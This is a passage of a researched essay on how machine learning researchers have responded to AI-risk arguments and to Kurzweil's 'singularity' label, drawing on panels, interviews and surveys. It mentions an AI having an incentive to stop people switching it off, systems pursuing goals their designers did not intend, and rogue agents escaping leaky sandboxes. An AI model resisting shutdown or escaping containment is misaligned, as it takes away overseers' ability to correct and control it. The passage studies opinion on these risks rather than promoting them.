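The most deliberate statement came from a panel on AI's long-term future that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up in 2008, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, both chairs, and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had held a famous meeting on recombinant DNA in 1975.

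Horvitz and Selman (2009) published interim findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel had split into three subgroups. One discussed ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. Another covered shorter-term problems, such as privacy and malicious software that learns about its victims. The third, "Pace, Concerns, Control," considered the long-term outcomes that the public hoped for or feared.

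Horvitz and Selman wrote that Kurzweil's writings perhaps best captured the utopian view of AI. For the catastrophic view they named no author, and pointed instead to popular novels and films about robots that escape control. They called both views "radical" and thought both frightened people, because both involved drastic change and often a loss of control over machines. The institute's case for AI risk fits neither view, since the institute started from a feedback loop that Kurzweil also believed in and argued, without relying on fiction, that it could lead to disaster.

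The panel had met the argument in some form, though, since its members reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. They evidently could tell the ideas apart, because the interim report lists separately their scepticism about the explosion, about a "coming singularity" and about a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation. The closest they came was a remark that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. The interim report alone does not show whether the panel's scepticism was a considered technical judgement or a shared professional reflex.

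The same subgroup also asked for research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. The institute asked for something similar in 2010, when it wanted guarantees about what an AI is trying to do. Some panellists went further and wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish its possible forms and estimate how likely and how dangerous each one was. Their recommendation suggests that they had not dismissed the whole subject as Kurzweil's.

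Kurzweil's fame may even have helped the subject get researchers' attention. Some panellists thought the study was taking place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman gave as an example *The Singularity Is Near*, both the book and a forthcoming film. If so, the association led some of the field's leading researchers to spend months on the long-term future of AI, but it also meant they had to calm public excitement. They did not entirely succeed, as AAAI's own list of press coverage begins with a July 2009 *New York Times* headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

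### A magazine's singularity issue

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineering society IEEE, devoted a special report to the singularity in June 2008. Its editor, Glenn Zorpette, opened with *Waiting for the Rapture*, which dealt mostly with immortality and named Kurzweil as the leading spokesman for the version of the singularity that promises everlasting life. Zorpette's main complaint was that the believers' dates fell conveniently within their own lifetimes. He acknowledged that other versions did not involve immortality, and he described machines building ever smarter machines, but he left it to science-fiction writers to imagine humans as prey.

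The institute still invited Zorpette to speak at its summit that year. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists him as a speaker, along with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

Zorpette was a journalist, and several of his contributors were not AI researchers either. One of them, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, made two objections. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008) he attacked careless extrapolation, using the example of devices that send signals from the brain to a computer. Their rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that it would match speech by 2020. Two points cannot support that forecast, since a straight line through them gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 20 letters, while an exponential gives about 1.4 million bits. Nordmann also objected that such visions divert public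 debate from the moral problems technology is already causing. The first objection does not apply to an argument that makes no forecast from a curve, but the second applies to any danger that seems remote, including AI risk.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, wrote the essay closest to machine learning. In the abridged text of IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he named Kurzweil as someone who expected superhuman AI within two or three decades, and described two camps of believers, one expecting a techno-utopia and the other a "techno-damnation" in which machines fight humans. He called their arguments plausible but not certain. He expected the singularity to be a period rather than an event. He wrote that a true general intelligence would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and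 the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and that getting there might take ten years or a hundred.

Brooks then asked whether machines would become smarter than people and decide to take over. He didn't think so, because people would put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and stay ahead. This is a separate reason for not worrying about AI risk, and an odd one for a critic to give, because Kurzweil also predicts that people will merge with machines. Brooks rejected AI risk partly because he agreed with Kurzweil on the point that Yudkowsky most doubted, not because it reminded him of Kurzweil.

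The issue also carried short statements from well-known technologists, who disagreed more than the editor's tone suggested. Gordon Bell of Microsoft Research basically supported the idea of a singularity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted one would happen in the next couple of centuries, but expected enormous consequences if it did, since humans would no longer be the highest sentient beings on the planet. Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, was sceptical and admitted that he did not know why.

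Jeff Hawkins, who was building AI software modelled on the human neocortex, gave the answer most relevant to AI risk. He defined the singularity as intelligent machines designing better ones in a rapid, exponential run (Good's loop), and said it would never happen. He argued that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially and that there are always limits. He also thought intelligence came largely from experience and training, so better hardware or algorithms would not be enough. Both objections are to the idea itself rather than to the people who believe in it, so they are not evidence that the label put him off.

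The magazine returned to the subject in June 2017 with *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. Kurzweil and Brooks were again among the people it asked, but this time the headline did not mention the singularity, and the introduction was about whether people should worry about machines that rival humans. Brooks still used the word in an essay in his series on the future of robotics and AI. He treated both issues as part of the magazine's regular look at the singularity, and wrote that anyone counting on it for a brain upload would need to stay alive for another couple of centuries.

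### LeCun and Jordan answer the question

The next three statements come from interviews with two of the most eminent people in machine learning. The interviewer raised the singularity in all three interviews.

In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked LeCun, who had recently become head of Facebook's AI research laboratory, how far AI would go and whether it would reach the "Singularity as described by Ray Kurzweil". LeCun answered that intelligent machines were clearly a matter of time and would eventually rival humans. But he compared research to driving in thick fog and thinking you are on a highway when you are in a car park with a brick wall at the far end. Perceptrons, rule-based systems and earlier neural networks had each brought a wave of hype and then a backlash, and he thought deep learning might do the same.

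He also had a mathematical objection. Exponential progress might really be the start of an S-curve, he said, and the singularity assumes something stronger than an exponential, namely an asymptote. The difference is easy to see in three simple growth laws for some capability V:

- dV/dt = kV gives an exponential, which gets very large but is finite on every date.
- dV/dt = kV² gives V = V₀/(1 − kV₀t), which shoots up to infinity at the date t = 1/(kV₀).
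- dV/dt = kV(1 − V/C) gives an S-curve that flattens out below the ceiling C.

With V₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, capability grows by a factor of 2.7 in ten years under the first law and becomes infinite under the second. The bracket in the third law represents what LeCun called damping or friction. He complained that futurists seem to leave it out, and added that they have an incentive to make bold predictions, especially about things they want to be true.

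The criticism about friction is fair to Kurzweil, but the one about an asymptote is not, because his equations never reach infinity, even with a rising growth rate. Hawkins had made a similar complaint in 2008, saying he disliked the term because a physical singularity involves some quantity going to infinity. The label did some damage here, because its mathematical sense led two technically minded critics to refute a claim that Kurzweil's model does not make.

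Piatetsky did not ask LeCun about AI risk, and LeCun did not bring it up. The friction objection would still apply, since diminishing returns might stall Good's loop, but the loop could stall well above human level. Someone can be certain that progress will follow an S-curve without knowing where it will level off, and LeCun had already said that machines would one day rival people.

In October 2014, the writer Lee Gomes put a blunter question to Michael Jordan, a statistician and machine learning researcher at Berkeley. In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014), Gomes asked whether Jordan's opinion of someone in Silicon Valley would go up or down if that person professed to be a big believer in the singularity. This comes close to asking directly whether the belief damages a person's credibility. Jordan didn't answer, saying that luckily he never ran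 into such people because he lived in "an intellectual shell of engineers and mathematicians". When Gomes pressed him, he said he would take off his academic hat and be entertained, as he is when he reads science fiction.

When asked again for his academic view of the singularity, Jordan called it partly philosophy and partly literature. He objected that its proponents produced no algorithmic ideas he could use. That is a reasonable test for a research programme. It would be a poor test for a warning, since a good argument that bridges will collapse need not include a better way to build them, but Jordan was not applying it to one. Neither he nor Gomes named Kurzweil or discussed AI risk in that exchange, so it shows that a leading researcher regarded the singularity as science fiction, but not what else he would have put in that category.

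Gomes interviewed LeCun for the same magazine in 2015. Gomes noted that LeCun had already disagreed with many ideas of the "Singularity movement" and asked why it was popular in Silicon Valley. LeCun repeated the S-curve point and then brought up Kurzweil. According to the extracts in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that Kurzweil sells a lot of books with his positive view of the future but has contributed nothing to the science of AI and has written no papers on how to advance it. A commenter there thought this too harsh because Kurzweil had pioneered machines that recognise printed characters and read aloud to blind people.

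LeCun also had technical objections to Kurzweil's forecasts, but his complaint here is that Kurzweil lacks the scientific papers that would make him worth listening to. Many early writers on AI risk would also have done badly by that test. LeCun did not apply it to them, but a reader easily could have.

Gomes then remarked that researchers he talked to were extremely dismissive of the singularity in private but much milder in public, and wondered whether that was because powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. If he was right, researchers were more dismissive than their public statements suggest. But this was one interviewer's impression, given without names or numbers, and it concerned the singularity, not AI risk. LeCun neither confirmed nor denied it. He said that researchers have to be optimistic about their work without overselling it, and that hype comes from people who are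 dishonest or deluded and makes life harder for serious scientists. Earlier in the interview, he had blamed past "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, on promises that people could not keep.

That answer suggests that researchers would have worried about hype even without Kurzweil, its best-known source. A researcher who had seen overpromising damage the field would have disliked any talk of imminent superhuman machines, whether the speaker was promising them or warning about them.

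The remark most relevant to AI risk came at the end, when Gomes suggested that LeCun did not expect people to be downloading their consciousness into computers in 30 years. LeCun agreed, but would not say never. He said that some things were worth worrying about today, and that others were so far off that people could write science fiction about them but did not need to worry yet. He was talking about uploading minds, so his answer applies only loosely to AI risk. A forum thread from around the same time, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), contains a clearer version. A participant there summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, that he agreed with Elon Musk that there would be important issues once it was, and that people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it. If the summary is accurate, LeCun's separate reason for not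 acting yet was that human-level AI was not near.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng's dismissal became the most quoted of all, and it does not mention the singularity. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) dates his interview with the website Fusion to late February 2015. The full text, in Splinter's copy of *The case against killer robots*, opens with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and does not mention Kurzweil.

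Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. The interviewer then extrapolated much as Kurzweil does, though without naming him, and asked whether there would be sentient AI if Moore's law were projected forward 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation systems had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, yet they were still much worse than human translators, so he concluded that people must learn in some other way. He considered job losses a bigger worry. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made the same contrast between killer robots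 and jobs in a conference talk a year later.

Ng was making a substantive argument about AI risk. He claimed that human-level AI is far off and that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, but the first claim could be true without the second. The comparison with Mars makes the second claim look obvious, because overpopulation there would follow centuries of settlement that people could observe. The institute worried that an intelligence explosion might leave no such interval. Ng did not address that possibility, though he probably knew of it, since he had served on the AAAI panel that reviewed the idea six years earlier and had been at Asilomar.

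Ng also described the danger as software that would "turn evil", and spoke of sentience and consciousness, as films about AI do. An AI that kills people because it has other uses for their resources need not be evil or conscious. In the forum thread, one participant separated three questions: whether an intelligent machine would have good goals, whether such a machine was imminent, and whether Hollywood had the danger right. The participant thought Ng would answer no to the last two, but found his view on the machine's goals unclear. If an association distorted Ng's picture of AI risk, it was more likely the killer robot than the singularity.

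The person who started the thread feared instead that Ng would push AI risk slightly back towards being a weird problem that only weird people worry about. Ng's own comment on the article gives that fear some support. He wrote that people could lay the argument to rest because enough thoughtful AI researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had criticised the hype about killer robots and "superintelligence". This is a source cue pointing the other way. A student who had never read Kurzweil could take it as permission to skip the argument because the right people had dismissed it.

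### Lipton's party question

*The AI Misinformation Epidemic* comes closest to a first-hand account of the irritation. Zachary Lipton published it on his blog, Approximately Correct, in 2017, while he was a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of California San Diego. He complained that public interest far exceeded public understanding, and that charlatans and bad journalism were filling the gap. For example, educated people quickly asked about the singularity when he told them what he did. He called it "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science", popularised by Kurzweil.

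Lipton used the word "singularity" only to report that strangers kept bringing it up. His essay is useful evidence of how researchers came across the idea. They heard about it in small talk with people who knew nothing about their work, and did not need to meet the institute's staff or read its papers. A researcher who has answered the same question many times may well be short with the next person, even if that person has a different argument.

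Lipton extended his objection to AI risk only loosely. Elsewhere in the essay he criticised a *Vanity Fair* article about Musk, Demis Hassabis and an AI Armageddon, so his examples of misinformation include both Kurzweil's singularity and stories of AI catastrophe. But his complaint about the article was the quality of the journalism. In the discussion below the essay, a reply to a question addressed to Lipton raised a separate objection, that public attention to sentient AI distracts from discrimination by algorithms, unemployment and recommender systems that optimise only for clicks. Nordmann had made much the same point nine years earlier.

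A commenter noticed at once that the distinction between Kurzweil's singularity and Yudkowsky's was missing. The commenter dismissed Kurzweil's version but wanted to read an informed criticism of Yudkowsky's, and complained that critics always lumped the two together. The commenter then quoted Yudkowsky's protest against "Singularity paste", which was ten years old by then.

### Counting seven statements

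| Statement | Who raised the singularity | Who named Kurzweil | Position on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2008 | The magazine, by commissioning the issue | Brooks | Separate reason: people will merge with machines |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | The panel | The panel | Sceptical; placed beside Kurzweil as "radical", with little reasoning |
| LeCun, 2014 | The interviewer | The interviewer | Not discussed |
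| Jordan, 2014 | The interviewer | Nobody | Not discussed |
| LeCun, 2015 | The interviewer | LeCun | Uploading too remote to worry about; the same view of AI risk in a video |
| Ng, 2015 | Nobody | Nobody | Separate reasons: too remote, and no productive work to do |
| Lipton, 2017 | Lipton, quoting strangers | Lipton | Touched on only through press coverage |

Somebody names Kurzweil in five of the seven entries in the table, so researchers certainly connected him with the singularity. The evidence that they also connected him with AI risk is much weaker. Nobody in the table argues that AI risk is a mistake because Kurzweil is mistaken, and the panel comes closest only by putting the two in one category. But this is weaker evidence than it looks that the association had no effect, since hardly anyone tells an interviewer that they rejected an argument because of who else supported it. The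 reasons people give may be the real ones, or they may have come afterwards.

The choice of questions also limits what these interviews can show. Gomes conducted two of the three interviews that raised the singularity, so his own interest in the subject accounts for a good part of the record. He and Piatetsky both asked about Kurzweil's topic or something close to it. The transcripts don't show whether Jordan and LeCun would have been just as dismissive, or quite interested, if asked about a machine that resists being switched off.

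Brooks, LeCun and Ng are also famous. Brooks was an officer of a robot company, LeCun ran a laboratory at Facebook and Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, so they had reputations and products to protect from talk of killer machines. Interviewers also seek out quotable sceptics. Some researchers did take the singularity seriously. A participant in the Ng thread pointed to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed in it and expected AIs to be indifferent to people if not hostile. In the undated essay *What about the Singularity?*, Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, wrote that on some days his own field scared the daylights out of him because of the singularity. He imagined a laboratory that builds a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and goes off to celebrate with the computers still running. He estimated that electronic speeds are six to eight orders of magnitude faster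 than the brain's. At those speeds, the machine would do roughly 8,000 to 800,000 years of thinking by nine on Monday morning.

### LeCun and Jordan in 2026

LeCun still makes the same objections, but he no longer mentions Kurzweil. LeCun, who has since left Meta and founded a company called AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was "deluded". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed recent incidents of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He also criticized a different group associated with AI risk, calling effective altruism "super toxic". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has paid for much of the work on AI safety.

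Park (2026), reporting for the South Korean news site iNews24, quotes him dismissing an AI takeover as science fiction at an October event in Seoul. He thought current AI mostly replayed knowledge that people had already accumulated, with mathematics and software development as large exceptions. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many areas, so no superpowered machine could suddenly appear and rule humanity. This direct denial of a sudden intelligence explosion is more relevant here than anything he had said about Kurzweil. He does see some danger from incompetence in present systems. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he warned that AI agents which act without being able to predict the results might be dangerous.

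Jordan also still classed superintelligence as science fiction in late September 2026, when he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it was "a science-fiction term". He was happy for people to discuss it as that, but thought it very harmful as the dominant topic. He blamed the label "artificial intelligence" itself for encouraging hysteria. He described the people who worry as naive young employees of AI companies, often trained in the humanities or philosophy, with no experience of engineering real products. This is a clear case of judging a claim by its source, in this instance a 25-year-old at an AI company.

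## Interviews and surveys of ordinary researchers

Journalists seldom ask ordinary machine learning researchers about the singularity. The fullest record of these researchers' views on AI risk is a set of 97 interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, conducted in February and March 2022. Several larger surveys cover the same topics in less depth.

### Ninety-seven conversations

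Gates chose 92 of the 97 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. The project's page, *Interviews*, lists the other five as outside recommendations. Gates remarked in the discussion under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that these five had thought unusually hard about the subject. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and 83 researchers let Gates release their transcripts with names removed.

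The invitations went to randomly chosen researchers, but the sample was self-selected. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually under 5%, which would mean more than 1,800 emails for 92 interviews. The people who replied tended to be sociable, to have time or to want the fee. The email was about the benefits and risks of AI in general and didn't mention AI safety, so nobody could decline because they thought AI risk was nonsense, and the sample could include researchers who would have thrown away a letter from the Singularity Institute.

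Gates (2022) described the method in a talk that June. Each interview centered on three questions. Will there ever be an AI with the abilities of, say, a chief executive, and if so, when? Will highly intelligent systems fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and is that dangerous? (Researchers call this the alignment problem.) Will such systems have an incentive to stop people switching them off, since a machine that is off can't reach its goal? The last two questions closely resemble the institute's 2010 argument. Gates introduced them by discussing ten years of progress in deep learning and an imaginary "CEO AI", and the scripted questions contain neither "singularity" nor "intelligence explosion".

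| Coded response | Researchers | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Never accepted the alignment argument | 40 | 41% |
| Never accepted the shutdown argument | 36 | 37% |
| Advanced AI will never happen | 21 | 22% |
| Misuse by people is a bigger problem | 17 | 18% |
| Other large-scale risks are more dangerous | 11 | 11% |
| Safety work requires knowing the type of AI first | 7 | 7% |

The numbers are rough because one person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the coding with only occasional corrections from Gates. The figures in the last three rows are probably too low, because they count only researchers who got into that discussion.

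The table also doesn't show how often people changed their answers. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point and 55 called it valid at some point, so at least 18 did both within the hour. Of the 30 who said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, nine later gave a date for it. People who changed their answer that quickly probably hadn't held it for long, and Gates found that most of the randomly chosen researchers had hardly thought about AI 50 years ahead. About 76% had heard of "AI safety", but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment".

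About four in ten researchers never accepted the alignment argument when a friendly academic explained it without the singularity label. Measuring any damage the label did to the argument's credibility would also require knowing how many similar researchers rejected the same argument when it carried the label, which Gates did not set out to measure.

### The reasons they gave

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often said that ordinary development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch any faults before release. Some thought that designers would not write a dangerous objective. Others said that people are not aligned with one another either, or that perfect alignment isn't necessary. Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument usually said that nobody would design the objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system.

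Those who thought advanced AI would never arrive most often said that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Gates also heard that intelligence needs a body, that human biology is special, and that another approach would have to replace deep learning first. Another objection, a milder form of Ng's point about Mars, was that nobody can predict how a future system will fail until it is closer, so there is little to work on yet. Gates was sympathetic to this if advanced AI is 300 years away, but much less so if it might be 20.

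None of these is an objection to Kurzweil, or to the kind of people who worry about AI. Taken at their word, the researchers had doubts that had little to do with the label, but Gates's method would have hidden most of its effect. A researcher who would have stopped reading at the word "singularity" never encountered it, and had a paid hour to hear the argument. Another might have decided years earlier, because of a magazine cover about living forever, that the whole subject was far-fetched. Asked in 2022 why the shutdown argument fails, that researcher would give a reason about objectives or oversight, and might sincerely believe it had always been the reason.

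Researchers did complain about the association with films. Gates found it very common for them to be frustrated with public perceptions of AI and to say that this was "not a Terminator situation". This complaint fits Ng's talk of machines that "turn evil" better than it fits the story about Kurzweil.

The coded results don't include a count of interviewees who mentioned Kurzweil, the singularity or science fiction, because the coders mostly sorted arguments, not vocabulary. That count would have to come from the 83 transcripts. The coders did note stray topics that at least three people had raised, and neither Kurzweil nor the singularity is on that list. Paperclips are, because six people mentioned them, in reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The coders did not apply these tags systematically, so the absence of Kurzweil and the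 singularity is only weak evidence that the subject seldom came up.

A simple word search could also mislead. The phrase "science fiction" appears in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), a conversation with a University of Toronto researcher who agreed to be named, because Gates invited him to put on a "science fiction forecasting hat" and describe the world in 50 years. Gates did not mean it as an insult. Duvenaud called himself a transhumanist and said he would love to be part of a planet-sized computer brain someday. He also worried about machines making themselves more powerful and about governments using AI to control people, and he was comfortable combining these concerns with transhumanism. He was not a typical interviewee, since he described himself as a hanger-on of the AI safety world, but a count of embarrassing words would have misclassified his view of AI safety.

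### Who was persuaded, and for how long

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

This suggests that many researchers were not firmly contemptuous of the subject. It is consistent with the simplest alternative to the label explanation, that they had never encountered a serious version of the argument. But researchers were asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, which could have been greater confidence that the argument fails. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%). There was no comparison group, and some people may have said yes out of politeness to an interviewer they liked. Gates believed that the interviewer's manner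 and standing mattered a great deal, and listed friendliness, knowledge of the field and a Stanford post among the things that had helped. If that is right, the source of an argument affects how people receive it, though in this case the source helped.

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for traits associated with accepting both arguments. Believing that advanced AI would happen at all was almost a precondition for being concerned about it. Distrust of Kurzweil's dates could have contributed to doubts that it would happen, but the interviews can't show whether anyone's doubts began that way.

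Two other patterns fit the label story less well. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. If the field's reputation had been putting people off, one would expect the opposite. But people who like an idea are more likely to seek it out, and by 2022 "AI safety" covered plenty of uncontroversial work on making systems robust. Researchers whose work was cited more, and those at higher-ranked universities, were also more likely to accept the arguments. The correlation between accepting both arguments and a university's overall rank was 0.37 among 67 people. Gates tested many correlations without correcting for this, so some will be flukes, but the results give no sign that AI risk appealed mainly to the field's fringe.

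The interviewees' answers are weak evidence about the researchers of 2006 to 2012, because many interviewees had never worked in the field when AI risk was presented under the Singularity name. Their median age was 30, and the median researcher with a known start date had begun a PhD around 2016, about six years before the interviews. The last Singularity Summit was in 2012, and the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013.

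### Polls from the Singularity Institute's time

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups, including attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence and the most-cited authors in AI. The conference attendees expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI sooner than the most-cited authors did, and they thought a catastrophic outcome was more likely.

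The gap between the two groups probably reflects who was in them rather than how they reacted to Kurzweil or the singularity label. Both groups answered the same questions, so a difference in wording cannot explain it. The people in the first group had chosen to spend several days discussing general AI, which few would do if they thought it impossible or centuries away. The highly cited authors had mostly earned their citations by solving narrower problems, and many were old enough to remember the last collapse in funding.

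Self-selection of this kind is common in surveys about catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. The specialists are self-selected, because people who already think extinction likely are the ones who go into that field.

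In the 2012–13 polls, the most-cited authors were less worried than the conference-goers. Among Gates's interviewees, however, those with more citations were more sympathetic than their colleagues. The two results are compatible because Gates was comparing ordinary researchers with one another, nine years later.

### The same idea without the label

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that asked AI researchers very similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The third added three more conferences and a journal, and researchers from these added venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

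Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the intelligence explosion by presenting an argument that "some people" had made. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents then estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The argument describes Good's feedback loop and adds a figure for the speedup, but the question mentions neither Good nor the singularity.

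| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Explosion argument broadly correct (median) | Even chance (41–60%) | Even chance (41–60%) | Even chance (41–60%) |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI (median) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Long-run outcome extremely bad, e.g. extinction (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Long-run outcome extremely good (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
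| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

At least half the respondents in each wave therefore gave even odds or better to an idea much like the one Hawkins had ruled out in 2008. They were more cautious when the question contained no argument. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI in the same period. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

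All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median probability given to the extremely bad outcome has stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% among 559 people in 2022 to 9% among 2,704 in 2023, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The decline followed a year in which ChatGPT appeared and AI risk got far more publicity, so publicity alone doesn't raise these estimates.

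To check these answers, Grace and colleagues asked separate random groups about extinction more directly. In 2023, one group of 1,321 people estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of 661 estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. In the first group, 47% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% in the second. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, but the gap may be due to chance in groups of this size. The 2022 groups had only 149 and 162 people. The median answers were 5% or 10% across versions and years.

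In a 2019 survey with 524 respondents, which Grace and colleagues summarise, Zhang and colleagues found a lower median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome. Michael and colleagues asked 327 computational linguists in 2022 whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. People can cite different surveys to argue that researchers take AI risk seriously or that most of them don't, but all of the surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field as a whole regards the risk as a crank's fantasy.

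In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked 671 people how far others' concerns about AI risk came from misunderstanding AI research. A majority answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%). Yet 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 671 were typical of all respondents, at least 13% of respondents held both views. Researchers can therefore have a low opinion of the people who usually warn about AI and still think the danger is fairly high, so a rude remark about futurists is a poor guide to what the speaker thinks of AI risk.

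Respondents were even more receptive when asked about a specific technical problem. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may carry out a request to the letter and miss what people wanted, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Researchers can hold this view without dismissing the problem, and it looks like the position LeCun took in the video, where he thought the problem was worth talking about but that it was too early to act on it.

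None of this measures the effect of the singularity label, because no version of the survey used it. The AI Impacts surveys were well suited to such a test, since Grace and colleagues often gave random groups different wordings of the same question, and small changes sometimes made a very large difference. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, which is close to Kurzweil's date for the singularity. For machines that could do every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. If that change in wording can move the forecast by about 70 years, the word "singularity" could well have shifted some answers too. The surveys didn't test this, although Gates and Collin Burns did compare researchers' reactions to different texts in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers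 Find Compelling?*.

### Laboratories and universities in 2025

More recent interviews do record what researchers think of the words. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. About half were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and others at relevant workshops and through contacts. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 accepted. The sample was not random, so it is unsurprising that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

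Participants used "singularity", "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, and only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion". Even specialists largely merged the three schools of thought about the singularity that Yudkowsky had tried to keep apart in 2007. One company researcher said, "Though it is mocked, the term singularity is good," and explained it as an event horizon, which is Vinge's meaning rather than Kurzweil's.

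So the word still attracted mockery twelve years after the institute gave it up. The academics also described a stigma attached to the idea itself. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though such ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A company researcher had the impression that academics could not talk about it for fear of losing funding. Researchers at the companies said their leaders encouraged these discussions.

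This is the most direct testimony from working researchers that the subject could damage a reputation. It comes from very few people, and the remark about funding is an outsider's view of universities. It also doesn't implicate Kurzweil. Field and colleagues trace the academic scepticism to decades of broken promises in AI and to a reviewing culture that rewards criticism. One professor said that if you aren't criticising, people assume you don't know enough. Company researchers instead attributed the divide to their first-hand experience of seeing the systems improve and confident objections fail. Some also thought that believers left universities to join the companies, which would make each side more uniform without changing anybody's mind.

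The stigma was not universal even among academics. ICML scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. That September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) used Good's phrase in its title. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who never spoke at a Singularity Summit, and Eric Horvitz, whose panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2009.

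## Reading experiments with machine learning researchers

Two studies gave machine learning researchers texts about AI risk and recorded their reactions. Neither was designed to test the singularity label, but both come closer to testing it than the surveys do, because participants were responding to specific authors and prose.

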